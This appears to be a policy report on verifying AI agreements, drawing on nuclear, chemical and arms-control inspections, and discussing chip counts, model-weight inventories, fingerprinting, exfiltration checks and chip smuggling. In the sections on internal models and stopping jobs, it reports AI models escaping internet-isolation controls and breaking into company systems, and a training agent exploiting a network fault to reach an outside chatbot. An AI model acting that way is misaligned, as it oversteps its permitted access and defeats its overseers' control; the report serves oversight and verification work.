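These calculations apply only to false entries, since a sample from the list can't include anything undeclared, such as a second storage site. Until the 1990s, this was the main weakness of nuclear inspection.

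### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited, and came close to making a bomb. Outsiders discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the war.

Iraq's agreement with the IAEA was not designed to find secret facilities. Baker gives several reasons why negotiators accepted this in the early 1970s. They expected national intelligence agencies to find any secret plants and report them. They thought few states could build, on their own, everything needed to make nuclear material, and that no government would let inspectors roam freely. The IAEA also had no good way to search. The first assumption failed in Iraq, and the others became less true as technology spread and states grew used to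 inspections.

Inspectors under the same kind of agreement also failed to notice secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. Yet Baker found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility that these agreements covered. The checks on declared material may have deterred diversion, or states may have found it easier to build secret facilities elsewhere.

In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea described a single small extraction of plutonium. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and laboratories found signs of several extractions. Some of the plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows roughly when North Korea extracted the plutonium. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. Other states also gave the agency information about undeclared sites.

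North Korea's false declaration helped the inspectors because it contained a specific claim that they could check against the samples. But it didn't give them the power to act on what they found. North Korea refused to let them into two suspected sites, later withdrew from the treaty, and built nuclear weapons. AI inspectors would have less evidence, since a chip keeps no lasting trace of the jobs it has run unless its designer builds in a log.

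South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and admitted this in 1993. It wanted inspectors to believe its account, but they could no longer count the weapons. Instead, they used old operating records to estimate how much enriched uranium the country had made, and compared the estimate with what remained. According to Baker, South Africa's cooperation also taught the IAEA what it would need to show that a country had no undeclared facilities. A government that might later want to prove it had stopped a secret AI project would need similar records, so an agreement should require owners to keep their original logs even if inspectors do not yet see them.

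### The Additional Protocol

Governments responded to Iraq by expanding what states declare and where inspectors can go. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997, states also declare uranium mines, closed facilities, other buildings on nuclear sites, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, although a state that cannot admit them may offer access to a nearby location.

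The extra declarations help even if the state lies, because a secret programme still has to get parts, staff and material. If a declared factory has made 5,000 centrifuges and the declared plants contain 4,000, inspectors can ask where the other 1,000 went. A similar discrepancy arose in Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used to block radiation, for hospital radiotherapy rooms. The shipping documents listed the purpose as filtering acid. Syria also cancelled the remaining deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor.

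The protocol's clearest success up to 2023 was in Iran. Inspectors sampled three undeclared sites, at least some after tips from other governments, and found particles of processed uranium at all three. They could not find out exactly what Iran had done there or how long it had gone unnoticed.

According to Baker, the Additional Protocol has no known major failures but is nearly untested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying it. An inspection system that catches only half of all cheats has an even chance of passing a single test. The record would also omit any undetected failures, though Baker argues that few successful weapons programmes stay secret, because states usually want their rivals to know about the weapons.

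Even with these powers, inspectors often can't decide whether a declaration is complete. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear material in 60 of the 132 states that had both kinds of agreement. It draws no conclusion on this for states without the Additional Protocol. Inspectors also depend heavily on national intelligence agencies. Baker considers the agencies' tips irreplaceable for finding suspicious sites, though other countries are more likely to believe inspectors' findings. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on the same agencies, which choose what to share and may have their own reasons for accusing a rival.

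### Syria's chemical weapons

Inspectors knew that Syria's chemical declaration was false but couldn't find the missing items. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* recounts that it joined under pressure from Russia and the United States, and to avoid American air strikes. Syria then declared 41 facilities at 23 sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to the website Al-Bab (2025).

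In 2014 Syria's declared chemicals left the country for destruction, and inspectors eventually confirmed that Syria had destroyed all 27 of its declared production facilities. The OPCW had certified only what Syria had declared, though some people on social media took the removal and destruction to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left. Syria later admitted that its first declaration was incomplete.

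Inspectors began finding contradictions in Syria's declaration in 2014 and have since listed 26 issues with it. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported that they had resolved only seven by May 2026. In 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the outstanding issues, and Syria did neither. The government had killed civilians with sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, three years after its declared stock had left the country.

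*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) recommends applying to AI a test that the US official Paul Nitze proposed for arms inspections. The test requires inspectors to detect any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. In Syria, inspectors noticed the contradictions in time but did not find the weapons, and other states failed to prevent their use. AI inspectors could be in the same position if they learned only that a few thousand chips were missing somewhere in a large country.

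After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors visit suspected sites, arranged interviews with former weapons experts and handed over documents. By June 2026 it had arranged 32 visits and supplied more than 60,000 pages, according to Syria's representative, as reported in the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May an OPCW team searching undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria found dozens of bombs and rockets. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* puts the number of bombs and rockets at more than 70 and also lists mixing equipment and ingredients for sarin. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

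The head of the OPCW said the find confirmed the organization's view, held since 2014, that the old government had withheld information, as reported in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Russia, which had supported Assad, disagreed. Its delegate told the UN Security Council in June that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that someone should examine the findings without political bias. But by September, Russia was praising Syria's progress. The physical evidence may have made the omission harder to dispute, but the government Russia had defended was also gone.

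Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration and destroyed them in August. In November, Ibrahim (2026) reported in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. Inspectors had also just identified what they believed was equipment for making or using such weapons. The old government had hidden nuclear material too, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

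Even a cooperative government may never complete its list of weapons and sites. The OPCW knows of more than 100 suspected locations besides the 26 that Syria has declared. Syria reported 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo to the inspectors, but the cylinders then vanished, and in early 2026 its army was investigating how. Israel bombed known stockpiles after Assad fell, and fighting in the region forced inspectors to leave Syria for several weeks in 2026. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts the country will ever have a completely accurate declaration. The OPCW has begun its own inventory of every site, weapon and piece of equipment instead of correcting the old list line by line (OPCW, 2026).

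### The American and Russian treaties

Washington and Moscow inspected each other without an international agency. Their first agreements, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote surveillance because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned medium-range missiles, added on-site inspections, as did START I (1991) and New START (2010), which limited long-range ones.

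Under these treaties, each side gave the other an up-to-date list of its missiles, launchers and bombers and their locations. Baker explains that if Russia reported the number of missiles at each base, a visit to one base could expose a lie, whereas the Americans would have to count at many bases to disprove a national total. An AI declaration should likewise list chips by building, or even by room. Several of the treaties also used serial numbers, which made it harder to replace a missing missile with another.

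Inspectors arrived at short notice, so the host had little time to move anything. The treaties limited the number of visits to between 10 and 28 a year. New START allowed 18, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Suppose a country has 60 declared sites and has falsified the count at one of them. Eighteen visits to different sites, chosen at random, would have a 30 percent chance of including that one. After three years of such visits, the chance would be about 66 percent. A quota this small deters cheating mainly because the inspecting country can also watch by satellite and choose its visits accordingly.

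The treaties protected this surveillance by banning interference with satellites and some forms of concealment, such as hiding mobile missiles under nets. They also let the host protect secrets during a visit. At New START inspections, staff opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. This is an early form of the managed access proposed for data centres.

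The two countries seem to have largely kept to the limits, so nobody knows whether the inspections would have caught large-scale cheating. The most serious accusation of secret cheating under the three treaties came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile. The INF inspections had ended by then, and Baker thinks the evidence probably came from remote surveillance. Missiles need test flights, which radar can detect. A hidden data centre doesn't require any activity that conspicuous, though it still uses electricity and gives off heat.

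New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and by the time the treaty expired in February 2026, American inspectors had not visited a Russian nuclear base for almost six years. Satellites could still count silos, but not the warheads inside a missile. Baker found in 2023 that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, but this finding covers how well they detected violations while they were running, not whether states will keep admitting inspectors when relations get worse.

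### What carries over to AI

Baker is cautiously optimistic about an agreement on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips, since states have already accepted similar burdens. Nearly all of them disclose where their nuclear facilities are, and many allow cameras and inspectors near sensitive equipment. Baker roughly estimates that visits to data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. But this comparison depends on researchers developing secure and affordable ways to check what a chip has done without exposing the owner's secrets.

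Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that states can strengthen quickly. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA inspected only research reactors at first. It later inspected all declared facilities, and it began looking for undeclared ones only after Iraq. It could adopt some changes, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote. Others needed approval in each country and took years longer, and many states still have not adopted the Additional Protocol. A first AI agreement could therefore give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites, even if they seldom used it. Negotiators may resist a system that is easy to strengthen because it can also be easy to weaken.

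Material balances should work better for chips than for plutonium in one respect, since inspectors can count chips exactly. Suppose a country starts the year with 50,000 chips, receives 12,000, exports 3,000 and scraps 1,000. If inspectors count 57,400 at the end, then

50,000 + 12,000 - 3,000 - 1,000 - 57,400 = 600

are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap. The weak figure is the 1,000 scrapped chips. An owner could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere, so inspectors would have to see each broken chip before its destruction. The balance also assumes that an item leaves one place when it arrives in another, which is not true of copied model weights.

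Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in other respects. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation and leave particles that a laboratory can find years later, while a room that once held AI chips looks like any other empty room. States also have few innocent reasons to hide a nuclear plant, whereas a company might keep a data centre secret for fear of thieves or competitors. An undeclared data centre would therefore be weaker evidence of a violation, at least until owners were used to declaring them.

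*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. When a treaty had only two parties, they inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation in 47 percent of cases. These inspectors used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras, eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did. But all ten clauses protecting surveillance by satellites and similar means were in two-party treaties.

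From this, Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a worldwide AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, which would continuously monitor things like electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Their figures cover which arrangements negotiators chose, but not which ones caught cheats. A treaty between only the United States and China would be more like New START, and the same data would then favour mutual inspection.

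The most useful proposal from Andersson Sundén and colleagues is to let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. In a *challenge inspection*, inspectors visit a suspicious site at another state's request, but according to the researchers, states have not requested such visits when the suspect had a powerful protector. An automatic trigger would spare governments from having to accuse one another. They would still have to agree on what counts as unusual, and a state could still refuse to let inspectors in.

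They also give several reasons AI would be harder to inspect. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is strong evidence of a violation, whereas AI chips have many civilian uses. The rules for inspecting chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, but AI inspectors would need to keep revising theirs. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could hire less specialised staff to count chips, but would need expensive experts to judge whether the recorded work was genuine.

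The IAEA's way of assessing a country may be easier to copy. Krawec examined 24 of the tools it uses, which draw on the state's declarations, the inspectors' findings, and other information such as news reports and tips from governments. Analysts look for contradictions among these sources. A state can control what it declares and sometimes what inspectors see, but controlling every foreign supplier's shipping records is harder.

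Krawec rated how feasible AI versions of three of these tools would be:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by AI companies | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

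Independent researchers could build the database without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version collects new material twice a day, and its analysts spend between a few minutes and an hour a day checking entries for the countries they follow. Krawec rates the hardware list lowest for feasibility because no international body can demand one, but the list would still be useful. News reports might lead researchers to a large new data centre, but they are unlikely to reveal 600 missing chips. That would take an itemised list and a count. A national government could also require such lists from companies on its territory before any international body exists.

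### What a trial inspection would have to show

States could test much of this in a working data centre before signing an agreement. The owner would declare its hardware and the computing work done on it. An independent team would then secretly introduce violations, and inspectors would try to find them under the agreement's proposed access rules. Without planted violations, a smooth visit would show only that the two sides can cooperate.

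Suppose the data centre has 2,000 servers and the team replaces the chips in 20 of them with dummies. Inspectors would need to open about 277 servers for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. At ten minutes each, that is 46 hours of work, so the trial would quickly show whether the visit was long enough. The team should also hide real chips in racks that the owner is allowed to cover, copy serial numbers onto substitutes, and run undeclared jobs to test the account of how many hours the chips worked.

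One successful trial would prove little. To show with 95 percent confidence that they catch at least 90 percent (the lower end of the IAEA's goal) of a given kind of violation, inspectors would have to find 29 out of 29. If they missed any, they would need more trials. Some trial visits should contain no violation, without the inspectors knowing which, to measure how often they raise false alarms. If they did so in 5 percent of visits where there was no violation, an agency making 200 such visits a year would make about ten false accusations.

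The trial would also have to measure how much confidential information the inspections revealed. A separate group of engineers could take everything the inspectors recorded and try to work out the owner's training methods or the size of its models. The owner, knowing the right answers, could judge how much had leaked. States worried about spying would probably find such a test more convincing than a promise of confidentiality.

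An exercise inside one building can't test whether a country's declaration is complete. The organisers would instead have to install a few thousand chips at an undisclosed site and ask a team to find them using delivery records, electricity data, satellite images and interviews. The search should have a deadline based on how long the chips would need to train a forbidden model. Finding them a month after the deadline would fail Nitze's test, which requires detecting a violation in time to respond, even if the inspectors had known all along that the declaration was false.

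## Whether model weights and their copies can be counted

An inspector who expects 58,000 chips and counts 57,400 knows that 600 are missing. Stealing model weights doesn't reduce the count, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. A developer could count its copies the day before a theft and the day after and get the same number, because the extra copy would be somewhere the developer hadn't looked.

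### What counts as a copy

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. RAND (2024), advising AI companies on protecting weights, noted that some frontier models were already at least that large. A thief may not need the whole terabyte, since compressing each parameter to half a byte halves the file and the model still works reasonably well. RAND also thought that a quarter of the weights might sometimes be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, because many large models use only some of their parts for each word. An inventory that lists only complete, unaltered files would miss both compressed and partial copies.

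Running a model also requires copying its weights into the chips' memory. The hypothetical company described earlier had six stored copies of its weights and 400 chips running the model. If the weights take up one terabyte and each chip has 140 gigabytes of memory, eight chips together can hold one copy with a little room to spare. The 400 chips then hold 50 complete copies, in addition to the six stored ones. These copies appear when the company starts a server and disappear when it switches the server off, so a list made in the morning could be wrong by the afternoon.

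Training also leaves behind intermediate versions, because developers save the weights at intervals so they don't lose the whole run if it crashes. Saving every six hours for 90 days leaves 360 versions unless somebody deletes them. The earliest are nearly useless, but the last few may be almost as capable as the finished model. An inventory could give the whole run one entry and list only the late versions separately.

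### Counting places, custodians and loads

A developer can list the places where it stores weights, the custodians who control those places, and the loads it has authorised, rather than every copy in memory. A load is one transfer of the weights into the memory of a group of chips. The list of custodians can be very short, however many copies each one holds. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it distributed its unreleased weights only to its partner Microsoft, which made two custodians.

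RAND's 2024 advice, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, is stricter for companies facing more capable attackers. A company defending against ordinary professional hackers can tolerate researchers copying weights to other servers, as long as it applies the same protections to every copy. RAND says the company should also either block copies that break the rules or search its network for them regularly.

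RAND recommended that a company protect its weights from criminal syndicates and disloyal employees by storing them in a few centrally managed places. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each new full copy, and the company would record it. At most 20 people would be able to make one. Companies did not necessarily work this way. RAND noted that many existing research tools, including popular debugging software, gave their users full access to the weights.

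With such records, a company can calculate how many stored copies it should have:

expected copies = copies at the start + authorised copies - deletions.

If an organisation starts with six copies of a model's weights, authorises four more and deletes three, it should have seven. Finding eight would mean that someone had made an unauthorised copy or failed to delete one. Finding seven is less informative, because the count would not include a stolen copy on a drive in somebody's home.

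Encryption can let the company count loads of the weights, which is easier than counting copies. RAND advised companies to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a separate management system. If every load needs a key from that system, the company can use its log to count loads. The hypothetical company should have 50 loads open at once, so if it counted 53, three would be unexplained. The company could also retire a model permanently by destroying the key. This would make every encrypted copy useless, including any the company had forgotten, but would not affect a copy saved after decryption.

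A log of copies is more credible if weights are hard to get out without using the logged procedure. RAND suggested limiting the data leaving a server that holds weights, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour, at which rate a terabyte would take about 285 years. It also suggested letting each approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. If every account used its full allowance to steal weights, together they could remove 600 gigabytes in a year, which is more than the whole model after compression to half a byte per parameter. RAND suggested a limit for all users together of below 1 percent of the weights a year, so a company would have to set the individual allowances much lower.

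A company can't severely limit its customers' traffic, so a thief who has taken over a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a separate, trusted computer rerun the model with the same random settings and check whether it would have produced those answers. Small differences are normal, because chips don't always round numbers in the same way, and the thief can still hide a little data in them. For a one-terabyte model, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the check would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200 days. The check would not catch someone who copied the file from a backup.

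RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities to protect trained models against the most capable states, using measures such as one-way data links. The facilities could be built with proven technology, but their software would be fixed and their connections limited, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, not for general use.

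### Recognising a model after it changes

Because a hash changes with every alteration, it can't show that two different files contain nearly the same model. A developer can record a new hash whenever it compresses its own model or fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of data). To recognise a version that somebody else has altered, the developer needs a *fingerprint*, a feature of the original model that altered versions keep.

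Simple comparisons can fail even in the easiest case, when the tester has the weights of both models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several methods on descendants of Llama-2-7b, an open-weight model from Meta. Two methods that compare the parameters directly gave clearly lower similarity scores for some heavily fine-tuned versions. After *pruning*, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, one of these methods showed almost no similarity, and the other scored below 0.58 in every case. A new method gave scores close to 1 for all the fine-tuned models. Because these are similarity scores rather than error rates, a tester still has to decide how high a score must be to prove descent.

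Testers can often only send questions to a service and read the answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports error rates for a test that works this way, using 3,000 prompts per model. Of the parent models the test named, 90 to 95 percent were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real relationships. Using more prompts made its positive results less reliable, because the test began to pick up weak similarities between unrelated models. When the researchers gave it one suspected parent to check, its positive results were almost always right. The test is therefore better for checking a specific suspicion than for finding unknown descendants.

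A search also produces more false alarms because most of the models it tests are unrelated. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures, among other things, the share of descendants that a test finds when it wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated models. Suppose that share is 85 percent, and a regulator tests 10,000 services, of which 100 use a stolen model. The test would find 85 of them and wrongly flag 99 other services, so more than half of its matches would be false. If it still found 85 but wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of unrelated models, about 90 percent of its matches would be correct. In either case, the regulator would need to see the company's records before acting on a match.

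Other researchers have tried to make the results easier to interpret. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a method that asks each model 250 factual questions and compares the models' most probable next words. The similarity of two sets of words is the number they share divided by the number of distinct words across the two sets. If each set has ten words and they share six, the score is 6/14, or 0.43. The researchers compare these scores with those of models whose relationship is documented. They use the results to suggest likely relatives, since a model's output cannot reliably establish its exact origin.

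A model can have several parents, because developers can merge two models or fine-tune one that someone else has already altered. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier tests looked for a single parent and could not guarantee a limit on their errors. Its method produces a set of models that should include all the true relatives at a chosen confidence level, such as 95 percent. An inventory could record the set and the confidence level instead of naming one parent.

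*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that a developer can use to check whether a suspect model descends from its own. The test uses information that only the developer has, the random order in which the original model saw its training examples. Examples seen late in training leave a stronger trace than early ones. If the suspect model also shows stronger traces of the later examples, it probably descends from the original, because an independently trained model should show no connection with that order. Developers have to keep a record of the order if they want to use this test later.

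Most of these methods work best when nobody is trying to defeat them. *Stemma* (2026) presents a test that needs only a suspect model's text replies, but it assumes that the model's operator does not detect the test questions, filter them or change the answers. That assumption is reasonable for a company that forgot to credit an open-weight model, but someone who stole a model could do all three.

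### Distilled models

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Someone can do this by buying ordinary access to the teacher and saving its answers. The student has its own weights, not a copy of the teacher's, and may have a different size and design. A perfect list of copies of the teacher's weights would therefore not include the student, even if the two models were almost equally capable.

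Researchers disagree about whether a distilled model, or "student", counts as a descendant of the "teacher" model whose answers it was trained on. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines a derived model as one made by modifying an existing model, as opposed to one trained independently from scratch. A student trained from scratch on a teacher's answers doesn't fit easily into either group. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* includes distillation among the changes a fingerprint might have to survive. A reported detection rate for "derived models" therefore may not cover distilled ones.

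Limits designed to stop the theft of weights do little against distillation, because distillation needs far less data. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each take up roughly four gigabytes, 1/250 the size of the one-terabyte model. The teacher's developer has to look for suspicious patterns of questions instead. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for customers who are distilling its models, including those who spread the work over several accounts, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞. A register of models could require the student's developer to name the teacher, but a developer that had broken the teacher's terms of use would have a reason to leave it out.

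### Internal and retired models

Some of the most important weights never leave the company that trained them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 reports that the main model was a research model, similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not plan to release. A register that lists models only from their public release, as McKernon and colleagues proposed, would never have included it. California's SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks, but these need not list the models either.

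OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, the model runs in isolated systems. During internal deployment, staff use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. During external deployment, it is available to customers. According to 日本時事新聞, the company reviews the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. These reviews would be a good time to update an inventory, since the company has to identify the model and decide who may use it. But a list that began with the first review would omit models still in research, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face.

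The count also depends on how the company defines a covered model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU's AI Act and, unlike the company's older Preparedness Framework, depends on legal thresholds for computing power. An internal inventory should therefore include models that fall under either framework and record which one applies.

Withdrawn models also have to stay on the list, because a company may keep their weights for decades. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. From then on, it would also preserve the weights of models with "significant internal use", a phrase that leaves room for judgement. The promise requires at least one surviving copy of each model and does not limit the number of copies.

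A retired model may still be running. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to software developers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the status of current and recently retired models. "Retired" usually means that customers need to switch to another model, but the word is ambiguous in an inventory, so the entry should record separately whether the company still offers the model, whether any chips are running it, and where the weights are.

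### Stopping the jobs a company knows about

A developer can halt a model without finding every stored copy if it controls all the machines running it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system the company built to do this. The system tracks every job that runs a model on OpenAI's research infrastructure, including those that generate training material. After someone decides to stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞 explains that the stop works through the shared software that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function. If Control Room itself fails, output from the frontier models also stops.

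OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the internal deployments and training runs it considered riskiest, and had not covered every job in which a model used tools. After the July incident, it paused research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, and then had to examine them individually before deciding which could resume. A central list of running jobs should make the next halt faster, though someone would still have to judge whether each job was safe to restart.

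The 35 seconds also don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. 日本時事新聞 reports that the job stopped after two and a half hours.

Control Room is a useful inventory of running jobs because even a forgotten job on the company's shared system should appear there. It isn't an inventory of weights, because a copy on a disconnected drive has no running job to track, and it couldn't track weights that a thief loads on other machines with other software.

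### Published weights

Open-weight models present almost the opposite problem. Nobody can list all the copies people have downloaded, even though anyone can list the models on a public website. The bill-of-materials study mentioned earlier covered 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads, for a total of at least 9.8 million downloads.

The number of downloads could be higher or lower than the number of surviving copies. A company that downloads a model whenever it starts a temporary server may add 1,000 downloads and keep no copy. Another company may download the model once and copy it to 1,000 machines. If the publisher later removes the model from the website, those copies remain. A leak is just as hard to reverse. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model that had leaked permanently, and possibly a second.

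A public register can still record who published a model, when, under what licence, with what hash, and which parent model the publisher names, although *TokenPrint* notes that publishers sometimes leave the parent out. Because the weights are public, the register's operator can run the stronger tests that compare weights directly and add missing family links. If a model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, the operator could use the register to identify its published descendants and the websites offering them, but not private users or unpublished descendants.

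### What an outside test could show

Different organisations would have to keep these lists, and outsiders would need different tests for each of them:

| Weights | Who could keep the list | How an outsider could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies of a private model | The developer and its other custodians | Plant harmless copies and see whether the developer finds them |
| Running copies | The developer and its cloud providers | Compare authorised loads with busy chips |
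| Internal models | The developer | Start from training records and look for the resulting models |
| Retired models | The developer | Choose one and ask the developer to produce its weights |
| Published models | A hosting website or a regulator | Sample public files and check their hashes and parents |
| Distilled models | The student's developer | Examine its training data, if it grants access |
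| Stolen copies | No lawful owner | No reliable test |

The first test should use a dummy model, since planting real weights could cause a leak. The developer would register the dummy like any other model. Auditors would then hide 20 copies in research clusters, backups and cloud accounts, some of them compressed or split into small files. If the developer found 16 within a week, its measured success rate would be 80 percent, though with only 20 copies the true rate could be between about 56 and 94 percent. The auditors should report the rate for each hiding place separately, because a search that works well on research servers may miss every copy in a backup. They could not use these rates to estimate how many real copies had already left the company.

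Auditors could look for unlisted internal models by randomly sampling large training runs from the records of the system that assigns work to chips. For each run, the developer would have to show which model it produced or that it failed. In an honest company, these records provide a reasonably independent check because the staff who compile the inventory don't produce them. A company that wanted to hide a model could falsify both the records and the inventory, and auditors would then need a count of its chips from someone outside the company.

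To check running copies, the auditors would choose several deployments without warning and test whether each used the model the developer had declared. They would need a trusted copy of the weights and the random settings used to generate each answer. With both, current methods can detect small changes. Rinberg and colleagues describe a related test that distinguished a model from a version compressed to half a byte per parameter after at most 300 tokens of output. Given one answer from each version, the test would pick the compressed one more than 99.9 percent of the time. Auditors could use such tests to confirm which model is answering, but not to determine how many other copies exist.

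Published models are the easiest to test because auditors don't need the developers' permission. Auditors could choose 400 fine-tuned models at random from a hosting website and compare the parent each publisher lists with the result of a weight-based test. That sample would let them estimate the share of models whose listed parent is missing or wrong to within about five percentage points, apart from errors in the test itself. They could measure those errors by first running the test on models whose full history they knew.

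## Whether AI chips can be located

Nobody can count every copy of a model's weights, so some researchers propose keeping a register of chips instead. Training a large model takes a lot of hardware, so a government that knew where all the chips were would know where to look for the models. This works only if the chips missing from the register are too few to train a model that matters. The best evidence on how many go missing comes from US export controls. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful AI chips, and it has normally refused licences for China.

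### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the newest estimate, gives a median of 660,000 Nvidia H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time and a third of China's. H100-equivalents measure computing power, so a newer chip can count as more than one. A register lists actual chips, and the median estimate for those is 466,000.

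Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first began with indictments and news investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100-equivalents) were diverted or missing. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then allowed for smuggling that nobody had noticed. In its simplest form, the calculation is

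total smuggled = amount smuggled in known cases / share of smuggling detected.

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI uses a central estimate of 25 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considers any rate from 10 to 80 percent plausible. If 150,000 chips reached China in known cases, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and 187,500 at 80 percent.

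The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are very wide and some of the same chips may appear in both sets of reports.

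Smuggling seems to have grown quickly. In late 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, thought the quantities were still fairly small but expected larger operations. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimates are 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. That is an increase of two thirds in the number of chips, but their total computing power tripled because smugglers switched to newer models. A register therefore has to record each chip's model, and the number of chips that can safely go missing falls as chips get faster.

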